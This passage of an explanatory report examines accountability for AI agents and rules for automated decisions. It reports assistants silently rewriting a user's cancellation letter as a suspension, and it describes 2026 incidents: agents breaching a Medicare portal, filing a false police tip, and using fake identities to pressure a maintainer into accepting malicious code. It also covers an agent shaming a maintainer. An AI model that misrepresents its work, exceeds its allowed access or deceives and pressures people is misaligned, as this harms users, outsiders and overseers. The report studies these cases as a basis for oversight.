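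In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Users who showed signs of having acted against their own values gave ratings well below average, often because they regretted it. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Training an assistant only to please users could therefore make this problem worse.

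The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. The assistant may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Why potential is not measured harm

The main figures in *Who's in Charge?* measure only the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values or what they did next. For example, if two people ask an assistant to write a message ending a relationship and both send it unchanged, one may have already decided and been struggling for words, while the other was unsure and let the assistant decide. Only the second person has lost anything, but the transcripts might look identical. Relying on advice is also often sensible, as when a patient follows a doctor's recommendation.

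The researchers looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message. They found signs of users adopting false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgements. They think these figures are probably minimums, because few people return to the same conversation to report that the advice turned out badly.

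Even a very accurate classifier can also produce many false alarms when something is this rare. If the model wrongly flagged 50 of every 100,000 conversations as a severe risk to the user's beliefs, about two thirds of the 76 it flagged per 100,000 would be mistakes. The study is better evidence that these patterns exist and cluster in personal conversations than of exactly how common they are.

Experiments differ on how readily people follow advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an assistant's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation, but also a study in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Discussing the decision with an AI or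 another person made no difference to the amount they chose, although they preferred the AI's advice. People evidently don't do whatever an assistant suggests, at least when their own money is involved.

### Does keeping the final click amount to control?

Someone who asks an assistant to write a letter usually still has to send it. Yang (2026) argues in *When History Overrides Intent* that sending the letter doesn't by itself give the user control over its effects.

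In Yang's main experiment, 360 people managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up. With an assistant's help, each wrote and sent a letter recommending the start-up to other investors. Then a major backer pulled out. All the participants chose to withdraw and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment.

The assistant's replies were scripted. For one group of 60, it wrote a letter cancelling the investment, as instructed, and 53 people sent it. For another 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, in line with their earlier enthusiasm, and didn't mention the change. The full text was on the screen, and participants could send the letter, ask for changes or hold it back. Forty-five sent the altered letter, seven sent a proper cancellation, and eight sent nothing.

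The second group had no more sense than the first that the assistant was questioning their decision or trying to change their minds. In other versions of the experiment, the assistant objected openly, so people could argue with it. Fewer people sent a letter in those versions, but every letter they sent was a cancellation.

The firmest result is that three quarters of one group sent a letter that contradicted their own explicit instruction. It is harder to say how many of these 45 people acted against their wishes. Afterwards, 11 said they had wanted to cancel and 34 said they had wanted to suspend. Those 34 may have noticed the change and agreed with it, or adjusted their views to match what they had sent. Either way, the answers are not very reliable. In the group whose assistant obeyed, 26 of 60 people also said afterwards that they had wanted to suspend, though at least 19 of them must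 have just sent a cancellation.

Assistants sometimes make this kind of change without a script. Yang had six models help a simulated founder think through whether to list a company on the stock market. The founder decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model's email described the listing as paused or delayed, and in nine it stated the decision cleanly. Yang designed the conversations to create a conflict between the founder's past and present wishes, so these rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday use.

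A final click gives a user real control if they know what it will do and can easily change it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. Yang proposes that an assistant drafting a letter point out any important departure from the user's instruction separately from the draft and get explicit approval for it. A note such as "You asked to cancel, but this letter only suspends the investment" would be enough.

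Even a useful question can reduce the number of people who finish a task. When Yang's assistant asked people whether they wanted its opinion before going ahead, 61% ended up sending a letter, compared with 88% when it obeyed without asking. That drop may be acceptable for a decision about $10,000. But if an assistant asked such questions about every email, its users would soon go back to clicking "approve" without reading.

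## People affected by someone else's agent

Outsiders affected by an agent usually can't stop it as its user can, and one example is the landlords whose viewings a tenant's agent booked and never cancelled. Three incidents in 2026 put other outsiders in a similar position. All three happened while organisations were testing agents or running them internally, and none seems to have caused serious harm.

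### The Medicare portal in Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, OpenAI was running an agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. While researching medical spending, the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine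 days after OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information, and offered Services Australia a briefing. The agency could repair its portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese could take his "extreme concern" directly to OpenAI's chief executive and order a forensic investigation (Open Magazine, *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, 2026). He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Patients don't have that kind of access to OpenAI. If the agent had reached their records, they would have had to wait for OpenAI to tell the government and for the government to tell them.

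### The false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The message said the writer had seen someone "matching the description" in the area. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

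Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip and found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the department called the delay "unacceptable" and that its officials met Anthropic's representatives. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

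A spam filter may have spared other people some distress. Without it, detectives could have told the victim's family about a new witness, or questioned a man who happened to fit the description. The police haven't said which murder the tip concerned, so the family may still not know it was sent.

### The software maintainer in a British test

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual traffic from one of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. The agent used fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

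AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. Before publishing its report in August, it worked with GitHub, the platform the agent had used, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. AISI also planned an independent review. In October, AISI (2026) said the incident had caused no real-world harm.

The maintainer could judge the code without knowing who had sent it, but would have needed that information to make a complaint. Several organisations had contributed to the incident. Anthropic had built the model, and AISI had given it internet access and run it with the developer's safety filters off. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that talk of an AI "going rogue" can obscure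 human decisions like these. If AISI hadn't accepted responsibility, the maintainer would have had to work out which organisation to pursue.

### How common are such incidents?

AISI says it can't yet tell how likely agents are to overstep their limits outside its test. In the test, agents went beyond the limits AISI intended in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those ten involved Mythos 5, which overstepped in about one in five of its 43 runs. But the conditions were deliberately permissive, and a faulty prompt sometimes led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

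After discovering four intrusions during security tests, Anthropic ran a much wider search, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This suggests that serious intrusions were rare in that set of transcripts, but it is weak evidence about milder incidents. Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip almost three weeks after publishing the result.

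These incidents became public because organisations kept logs, searched them and published what they found. Few people who run an agent at home will do that, and a landlord who blames a missed viewing on a careless tenant has no reason to report an AI incident.

Ordinary use of AI agents does place some burdens on outsiders. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular open-source project used to get two or three reports of software flaws a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and he thinks more people are using AI to produce them. Robinson spoke of two to eight hours of a maintainer's time. If each report took that long, 200 would take 400 to 1,600 hours, and 1,600 hours is about a year of full-time work. Because no single report does much damage, this burden would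 not show up in a count of serious incidents.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2026. A company that supplies an AI system intended to interact directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The same article has separate rules on deepfakes and on marking AI-generated content.

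If the tenant's agent writes to a landlord in the EU, its supplier should arguably have built in a notice that it is an AI. The supplier might reply that the agent is meant to interact with the tenant, who already knows this. An agent that fills in web forms is a harder case, because it may not be interacting with a person and the form may have no place for a notice.

The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system is released, so Article 50 might not have applied to incidents like these three even if they had happened in the EU. Many developers don't build in disclosure voluntarily. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined don't identify themselves as AI by default.

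Disclosure would still help the landlord, who might ask a human to confirm before holding a viewing. But Article 50 doesn't require the notice to identify whose agent it is.

### Linking an agent to a responsible party

In February 2026, an agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. A maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it under the project's policy on AI. *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* (Larson, 2026) describes how the agent then produced a blog post meant to shame him publicly. The news site Ars Technica later published an article with apparently AI-generated quotations that their supposed source disputed. According to the AI Incident Database, a public log, Ars Technica retracted the article and apologised to Shambaugh. He could get this apology because he knew who had published the article, whereas whoever ran the agent was anonymous.

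An agent identifier is meant to make it easy to find the people behind an agent. Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running copy of a system could carry an identifier, which people dealing with it could use to look up information about it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues added credentials showing which user had authorised an agent and what it was allowed to do.

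One way to identify agents already works for web traffic. A company publishes a public key and signs each request its agent makes with the matching private key. Websites can then use the public key to check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The signature identifies the company that runs the agent but not the customer who sent it.

An identifier could work like a car's number plate. The landlord would report the identifier to the company, which would contact the tenant or suspend the agent without revealing the tenant's name. This works only if developers attach identifiers, if websites and email services display them, and if somebody answers complaints.

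People who run agents on their own computers can leave the identifier off, and those who intend harm surely will. A website can't simply block unsigned requests, because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs either. The identifier also has to come from software the agent can't alter. The agent in AISI's test invented several identities, so a rule that relied on it to give its real one would have failed.

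### Letting a site refuse agents

Since 1994, websites have been able to publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should not access. This works only if a visitor's operator has programmed it to read the file and comply. According to the technical standard, these files don't control access, so a site that wants to enforce a refusal needs a login or a technical block.

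Some companies argue that an agent acting for a user isn't the kind of robot that robots.txt was meant for. Perplexity, an AI search company, says that its tool for fetching pages at a user's request generally ignores the file. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the agent has the same permissions as the customer it works for.

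Perplexity has a point when an agent does only what its user could do by hand. A shop that blocks every agent makes it harder for customers to compare prices, and a blind customer may depend on software to use the site at all. But an agent can do in a minute what would take a person all day, and a landlord who gets forty requests has to deal with them. Sites could reasonably accept identified agents and limit how many bookings each can make and how many messages it can send.

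Small projects have fewer options. Matplotlib's policy was clear, but a volunteer maintainer still had to spend time enforcing it and became a target. A refusal signal would not have prevented the Medicare breach either, since that agent got past an actual barrier.

### Reporting incidents to the people affected

A duty to report incidents would help people who don't know that an agent has affected them. Its value depends on when the clock starts. In both cases where a company had to notify an outsider, most of the delay came before the company knew:

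| | From the agent's action to the company's discovery | From discovery to telling the outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

A rule giving companies three days from discovery would have cut the total to at most 57 days in the first case and 75 in the second. Monitoring agents while they run would have saved much more time. AISI found its own incident within about three days of the first unauthorised action, after its general security monitoring picked up the traffic.

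The White House has started to demand more from AI companies. Anthropic's October disclosures prompted a directive to AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A White House task force also told companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026).

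Reports to a government don't necessarily reach the people affected. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, but doesn't require them to tell the victims. It defines these incidents by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so a false tip that ended up in a spam folder probably wouldn't count.

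Even a company that reports voluntarily may not name the organisations involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds their names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons not to name them publicly, but people whose data or applications an organisation holds then depend on it to tell them what happened.

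A report also has to reach somebody who can act on it. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Organisations need a contact for urgent reports of incidents like this, and outsiders without a security team need somewhere to report a suspicious agent.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Liability lets an injured person claim money from whoever is responsible. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is a simple example. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot said that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel, as another page on its website explained. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied and was refused.

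Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

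The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is sound. A company that saves money by replacing staff with software should still be responsible for the information the software gives customers.

Moffatt had advantages that most outsiders lack. The chatbot was on Air Canada's own website, so it was clear whom to sue. Moffatt was also a customer, had a screenshot of the answer and could calculate the loss from two fares. The landlord would first have to identify the tenant or the company behind the agent, then show that one of them had been careless. Courts in many common-law countries are also reluctant to award damages when one stranger's carelessness causes another only financial loss. And the landlord's few wasted afternoons would rarely justify a lawsuit.

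New EU rules on defective products remove part of this difficulty. They treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not wasted time. Only individuals can claim, so a police department or a government agency could not. The European Commission also proposed making fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew that proposal in 2025.

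Some claims may come from groups that weren't harmed. An AI safety group has sued OpenAI, whose agents allegedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a security test. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that clearer civil liability might help with failures in testing. He thought the larger question was who is responsible for agents once businesses release them for general use, and said that people must be, because people create agents and give them their tasks.

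For small losses, a complaints service run by the agent's supplier would be more useful than a right to sue. It could stop the agent, cancel the remaining viewings and pay a small fixed sum for wasted time. The supplier, unlike the landlord, knows who the tenant is, so it could recover the money if the tenant was at fault.

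## Rules for deciding how much autonomy to allow

Before a council lets software refuse housing benefit, it has to decide whether checking each refusal is worth the cost, given the harm wrong refusals do. US courts have a test for this kind of question, and the Canadian government uses a questionnaire. A simple formula can also help by showing which facts matter most. Some critics think all such weighing is incomplete, because people may have a claim to be heard even when the decision is right.

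### Mathews v. Eldridge

George Eldridge began receiving US disability benefits in 1968. Four years later, the agency handling his case sent him a questionnaire, obtained medical reports and told him that he no longer seemed to be disabled. He disputed this in writing, but the agency stopped his benefits and allowed him a hearing only afterwards. He argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled him to a hearing before they stopped.

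The Supreme Court had given people on welfare that right in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it refused to extend the right to disability benefits and said that courts should weigh three things:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and how much additional safeguards would probably reduce that risk
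3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

The Court thought Eldridge's interest was weaker than a welfare recipient's because disability benefits don't depend on financial need. It also thought that officials could judge medical reports fairly well on paper, and that hearings for everyone would be expensive. If Eldridge won later, he would get back payments, although people typically waited more than a year. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that a lender had already foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

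The two sides also disagreed about the error rate, putting the reversal rate at 58.6% or 3.3% depending on which cases they counted. The higher figure covered only decisions that people had appealed to a hearing, so it had the same weakness as the overturn rates that US health insurers report. The Court treated these figures as relevant but not decisive.

Suppose a US agency ran the council's housing benefit system. The claimant could lose her flat, so her interest is strong. An out-of-date tax record creates a risk of error, and showing her the earnings figure before the decision would remove much of that risk for little money. A full hearing before every refusal would cost far more and might add little. The test is useful here because it focuses on what each safeguard would achieve, which is a better question than whether there is a human in the loop.

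US courts also require notices that people can use. Landau and colleagues cite *Goldberg*, which required that the chance to be heard suit the "capacities and circumstances" of the people concerned, and a 1985 ruling that a claimant must be able to understand the notice. A letter that cites three regulations and a code number would probably not meet these requirements.

The due process test in Mathews v. Eldridge has no scale for comparing a family's home with an agency's budget, so two judges can agree on the facts and reach opposite results. The Court also said that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so they may not protect someone with an unusual work history. The constitutional guarantee restrains only the government, so a bank's customer can't use it against the bank.

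### Citron's due process for automated systems

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation undermines two protections. A US agency normally has to publish a draft and take comments when it makes a general rule, and it has to give notice and a chance to be heard when it decides one person's case. A programmer who translates a benefits law into code may change the rule without any public comment, and the program then applies the changed rule to thousands of people who get no useful explanation.

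Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. One group of mistakes led the state to deny health coverage to people with breast cancer because of income limits that weren't in the law.

Citron also noticed that the *Mathews* test undervalues safeguards against this sort of mistake. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find a fault in the code that costs one claimant $3,000. Paying for the expert looks absurd if the court considers only her case. But if the same fault affects a thousand claimants, it costs them $3 million in total, and a single investigation could fix it for everyone. A court should therefore count the benefit to all of them.

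Houston's school district used a private company's statistical scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not check their scores. The district told them it would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score because rerunning the whole analysis was expensive and might change everyone else's results. In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

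Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that officials who hear appeals explain in detail why they relied on a system's output. She also proposed that agencies publish and test their code, and that they not automate decisions that call for discretion.

The audit trail is probably the most useful of these for the housing benefit claimant, because it would show where the earnings figure came from. Publishing code helps less now than it did in 2008. A lawyer could compare the Colorado system's rules with the statute, but a model trained on past cases may contain no readable rule, so testing matters more. Whether a decision follows a fixed rule or requires discretion is also an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is to automate, since the harmful averaging in Robodebt was a fixed rule.

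### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government sets many safeguards in advance instead of leaving a judge to decide them. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new systems since April 2020, and the government last amended it in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

A department first has to complete and publish an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover the project, the software, the data, the type of decision and its effects on people, including how long those effects last and whether they are reversible. The percentage of risk points the department scores determines which of four levels applies.

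The table gives the main requirements from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft it consulted on before the 2025 amendment.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely effects | Little or none, brief, easy to reverse | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
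| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes | Yes, pointing to the published explanation | Yes, pointing to the published explanation |
| Explanation | General, on a website | Also individual reasons for any refusal | Also individual reasons for any refusal | Also individual reasons for any refusal |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
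| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The 2023 text of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* did not require notice at Level I, so the proposal to require it was new. According to the current assessment tool, human involvement and expert review still increase with the level, and departments must, at every level, offer any applicable way to challenge a decision.

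Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has a good structure because people can contest even a minor decision, while departments save their staff's time for decisions that could do lasting damage. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has only one high-risk category for decisions as different as a job rejection and the price of life insurance. Canada's directive also covers systems that merely assist an official. Under the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a tool that filters CVs or summarises a client's file for an officer has to comply.

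The scoring is less convincing. Questions about effects on people account for 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the 55 for data. A system that got every point for its effects and for the type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need another 26 or so from other areas to reach Level III. A simple program that used little data could therefore stay at Level II, where no human has to decide, even if its mistakes severely harmed people. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer to a question, although choosing the highest would be more cautious.

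Mitigation can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. For example, a benefits system that scores 95, or 56% of the maximum, belongs at Level III. The reduction lowers its score to about 81, or 48%, which moves it to Level II, where the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision.

A reduction makes sense in principle, because an agency that corrects its mistakes quickly can safely automate more. But an agency can get the 80% from any of the mitigation questions, including those on consultation, data quality and privacy, so one with excellent privacy controls and a slow appeal process might qualify. It would be better if the reduction depended on how many mistakes people get corrected.

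The directive's scope also has gaps. It applies to about 97 federal institutions but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays out several benefits. It excludes systems that only apply a straightforward legal criterion, such as a minimum age. A program that compared recorded income with a legal limit might be excluded for the same reason, even though the danger to the housing benefit claimant comes from the income record rather than the limit.

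### A model of expected cost

Neither the *Mathews* test nor the Canadian score says how good an appeal process has to be before automation is the better choice. A rough model can:

cost per decision = review cost + error rate × [(1 − *q*) × uncorrected harm + *q* × corrected harm]

Here *q* is the share of errors corrected on appeal. The harm is the cost of a wrong decision to the affected person, in euros. Corrected harm is the part that remains after a successful appeal, such as weeks without money. The model leaves out the cost of appeals for now.

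Suppose that software alone gets 4% of decisions wrong, and that a human review costing €25 reduces this to 2%. An error does €2,000 of harm if nobody corrects it and €200 if somebody does. These numbers are invented, but they aren't outlandish for a benefit claim. The costs per decision are:

- **Automated:** 0.04 × (2,000 − 1,800*q*) = 80 − 72*q*
- **With human review:** 25 + 0.02 × (2,000 − 1,800*q*) = 65 − 36*q*

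Automation is cheaper when 80 − 72*q* is less than 65 − 36*q*, which means when *q* is greater than 15/36, or about 42%.

| Share of errors corrected (*q*) | Automated | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €80 | €65 |
| 16% | €68 | €59 |
| 42% | €50 | €50 |
| 80% | €22 | €36 |
| 100% | €8 | €29 |

An easier way to derive the 42% is to compare the cost of preventing an error with the harm the error does. Review costs €2,500 per 100 decisions and prevents two errors, so preventing one error costs €1,250. Review is worth paying for if the average error does more than €1,250 of harm. The average harm is close to €2,000 when few people appeal successfully and falls towards €200 as more do. It reaches €1,250 when 42% appeal successfully.

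In the earlier example of 100 people wrongly refused benefits, only 16 got them in the end. At that rate, the council should keep its reviewers. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appeal 11.5% of refusals. This also suggests that *q* is often well below 42%, although people may be more likely to appeal wrong refusals.

### When harm can't be undone

If an appeal comes too late to help, as when a tenant has already lost her flat, a wrong decision does as much harm if it is corrected as if it is not. If that harm is €2,000 either way, an automated decision costs €80 on average and a reviewed one costs €65, however many people win their appeals.

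Irreversible harm justifies review only if it is also large. If an error did €1,000 of harm that nobody could undo, automation would cost €40 and review €45. This is a reason to send the most damaging decisions to a reviewer and let the software handle minor ones. The council could review every refusal that would leave a tenant unable to pay the rent and automate refusals that involve only a few euros.

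### When reviewers catch too little

The result depends heavily on the assumption that review halves the error rate, and the evidence on human reviewers gives little reason to take this for granted. If review reduced errors only from 4% to 3%, preventing one error would cost €2,500, which is more than even the €2,000 harm from an irreversible error. Automation would then be cheaper at every value of *q*.

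The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which enforces data protection rules on the EU's own institutions, counts human oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. In the model, if nobody appeals, reviews that cost €25 each must prevent at least 1.25 errors per 100 decisions to justify their cost. A council could check this by having auditors recheck a sample of decisions from before and after review.

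It should also compare both options with cheaper safeguards. Suppose the council showed every claimant the earnings figure before deciding. If this cost €3 per claim and reduced the software's errors from 4% to 2.5%, the cost per decision would be:

3 + 0.025 × (2,000 − 1,800*q*) = 53 − 45*q*

That costs less than human review at every value of *q*. It also costs less than plain automation unless *q* is at least 100%, when the costs are equal. The 2.5% is a guess, but claimants can spot the mistake this safeguard targets more easily than reviewers can.

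### Adding the cost of appeals

Appeals take both the person's and the deployer's time. If each successful appeal costs €300 in total, including that amount raises the harm from a corrected error from €200 to €500. The cost of automation becomes 80 − 60*q* and the cost of review becomes 65 − 30*q*, so automation is cheaper only if *q* exceeds 50%. If an appeal cost €1,050 or more, automation would never be cheaper with these numbers, because correcting an error would cost at least as much as preventing one.

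Unsuccessful appeals affect the threshold only if one system attracts more of them than the other. If people trusted the software less and filed one more unsuccessful appeal for every 100 decisions, each automated decision would cost €3 more and the threshold would rise to 60%.

Appeal costs also give the deployer a bad incentive. The formula adds up everyone's costs, but a lender or an insurer pays mainly its own. Suppose it pays the full €300 for each appeal and none of the harm. With *q* at 50%, appeals against automated decisions cost it €6 per decision. If it hides the appeal form and *q* falls to 10%, they cost it €1.20. This saves it €4.80 per decision but raises the harm to the people affected from €44 to almost €73. So a deployer that minimises its own costs will automate too much and make appeals too difficult, unless regulation, compensation or competition makes it bear more of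 the harm.

### When some people can't appeal

An average value of *q* can hide large differences. Landau and colleagues want appeal processes to be equally usable by people with different incomes, languages and levels of education.

Suppose, again leaving out the cost of appeals, that half the claimants have help from a friend or an adviser, so 80% of the errors in their cases get corrected. The other half have no help, and only 20% of the errors in their cases get corrected. The average correction rate is 50%, which is above the 42% threshold.

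| | Automated | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants with help (*q* = 80%) | €22.40 | €36.20 |
| Claimants without help (*q* = 20%) | €65.60 | €57.80 |
| Average | €44.00 | €47.00 |

Automation saves an average of €3 per decision, with a gain of €13.80 on each claimant who has help and a loss of €7.80 on each claimant who doesn't. In practice, both groups lose, because the council keeps the €25 it no longer spends on reviewers, while automation doubles the harm that errors do to claimants. Those without help bear three quarters of that harm.

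Reviewing only the second group's claims would lower the average to about €40, but the council may not know who belongs to that group, and sorting claimants by education or language could be unlawful. The council could instead pay for advisers who help people appeal, or correct errors without waiting for an appeal. When one claimant shows that a tax record is out of date, the council can look for others with the same problem. This raises *q* most for people who would never have complained.

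Landau and colleagues also suggest that when an agency tests a new system on real cases, nobody in the test should end up worse off than under the old system. This rule is reasonable for a trial, but demanding for a permanent system, since almost any change makes somebody worse off.

### Dignity and arbitrary power

In the model, an appeal is valuable only because it corrects errors. If the software never made a mistake, a council could save money by abolishing appeals and no longer explaining its decisions, but many people would still object.

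In the year *Mathews v. Eldridge* was decided, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected that the Court had valued procedures only for their accuracy and cost, and had neglected other things people want from them, including dignity and equality. People who take part in decisions about their own lives are treated as having something to say, which they aren't if they only receive the result, even a correct one.

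In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom means not being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit thinks people can accept a government's power over them if they can contest what it does. On this view, a benefits agency that nobody can question has too much power over its claimants, even if all its decisions happen to be right.

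The formula could include these concerns by giving human involvement its own value. With the original numbers, automation's advantage is largest, at €21, when people get every error corrected. Review would be better at every value of *q* if having a human take part were worth more than €21 to each person. But nobody knows how to measure that value, and putting a price on it means accepting that a deployer may remove human involvement whenever review becomes expensive enough. People who defend a right to be heard usually mean that it limits such trades. Landau and colleagues similarly treat the ability to contest government decisions as a requirement. They say that some AI techniques may be incompatible with this requirement and that agencies should not use those techniques where it applies.

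### Why accurate automation may serve people better

The best reply to these arguments is that human decisions can be arbitrary too. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of US asylum cases by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, found that Colombians in one Miami court had an 88% chance of asylum with one judge and a 5% chance with another. Although a human heard their cases, the applicants assigned to the second judge seem no less subject to someone's arbitrary will than they would have been with a consistent program.

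Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) are strongly critical of autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, but they concede that mood, hunger and lack of sleep don't affect an AI agent as they affect people. They add that agents can reproduce human biases from their training data, that language models often give different answers to similar questions, and that treating everyone the same can disadvantage people who need more help.

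Simple statistical rules have also done well against experts. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies comparing their predictions of health and behaviour, and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The rules were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts in at most one in six.

More accurate decisions can give the people affected more freedom. A defendant who stays in jail because a judge misjudged him loses far more agency than one who goes home on a program's advice. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on several years of New York bail cases and estimated that using its predictions could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing missed court dates. The estimate came from a simulation, and the judges may have had aims that the model ignored.

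Like Huq's argument, this evidence counts against requiring a human for every decision, but not against letting people question decisions. The asylum applicants' main problem was that their fate depended on which judge they got. An effective appeal might have helped them. Replacing the judges with software that nobody could question would have solved that problem, but left applicants with no way to challenge a wrong decision.

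Consistency is also less attractive when everyone uses the same system. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary rejection by a single employer may not wrong an applicant, who can try elsewhere. But if all the employers in a field use the same tool, the same quirk can shut her out of the whole field. One error can then do much more harm than the loss of one job, which under the cost model is another reason to use human review or several different tools.

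People's sense of fairness weakly supports the same conclusion. Safin and Balta cite research in which people thought decisions delegated entirely to AI were procedurally less fair than those in which an official took part, and trusted the official less as a result. These perceptions don't prove that full delegation is unfair, but claimants who distrust an agency may tell it about fewer of its mistakes.

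### The case against fully autonomous agents

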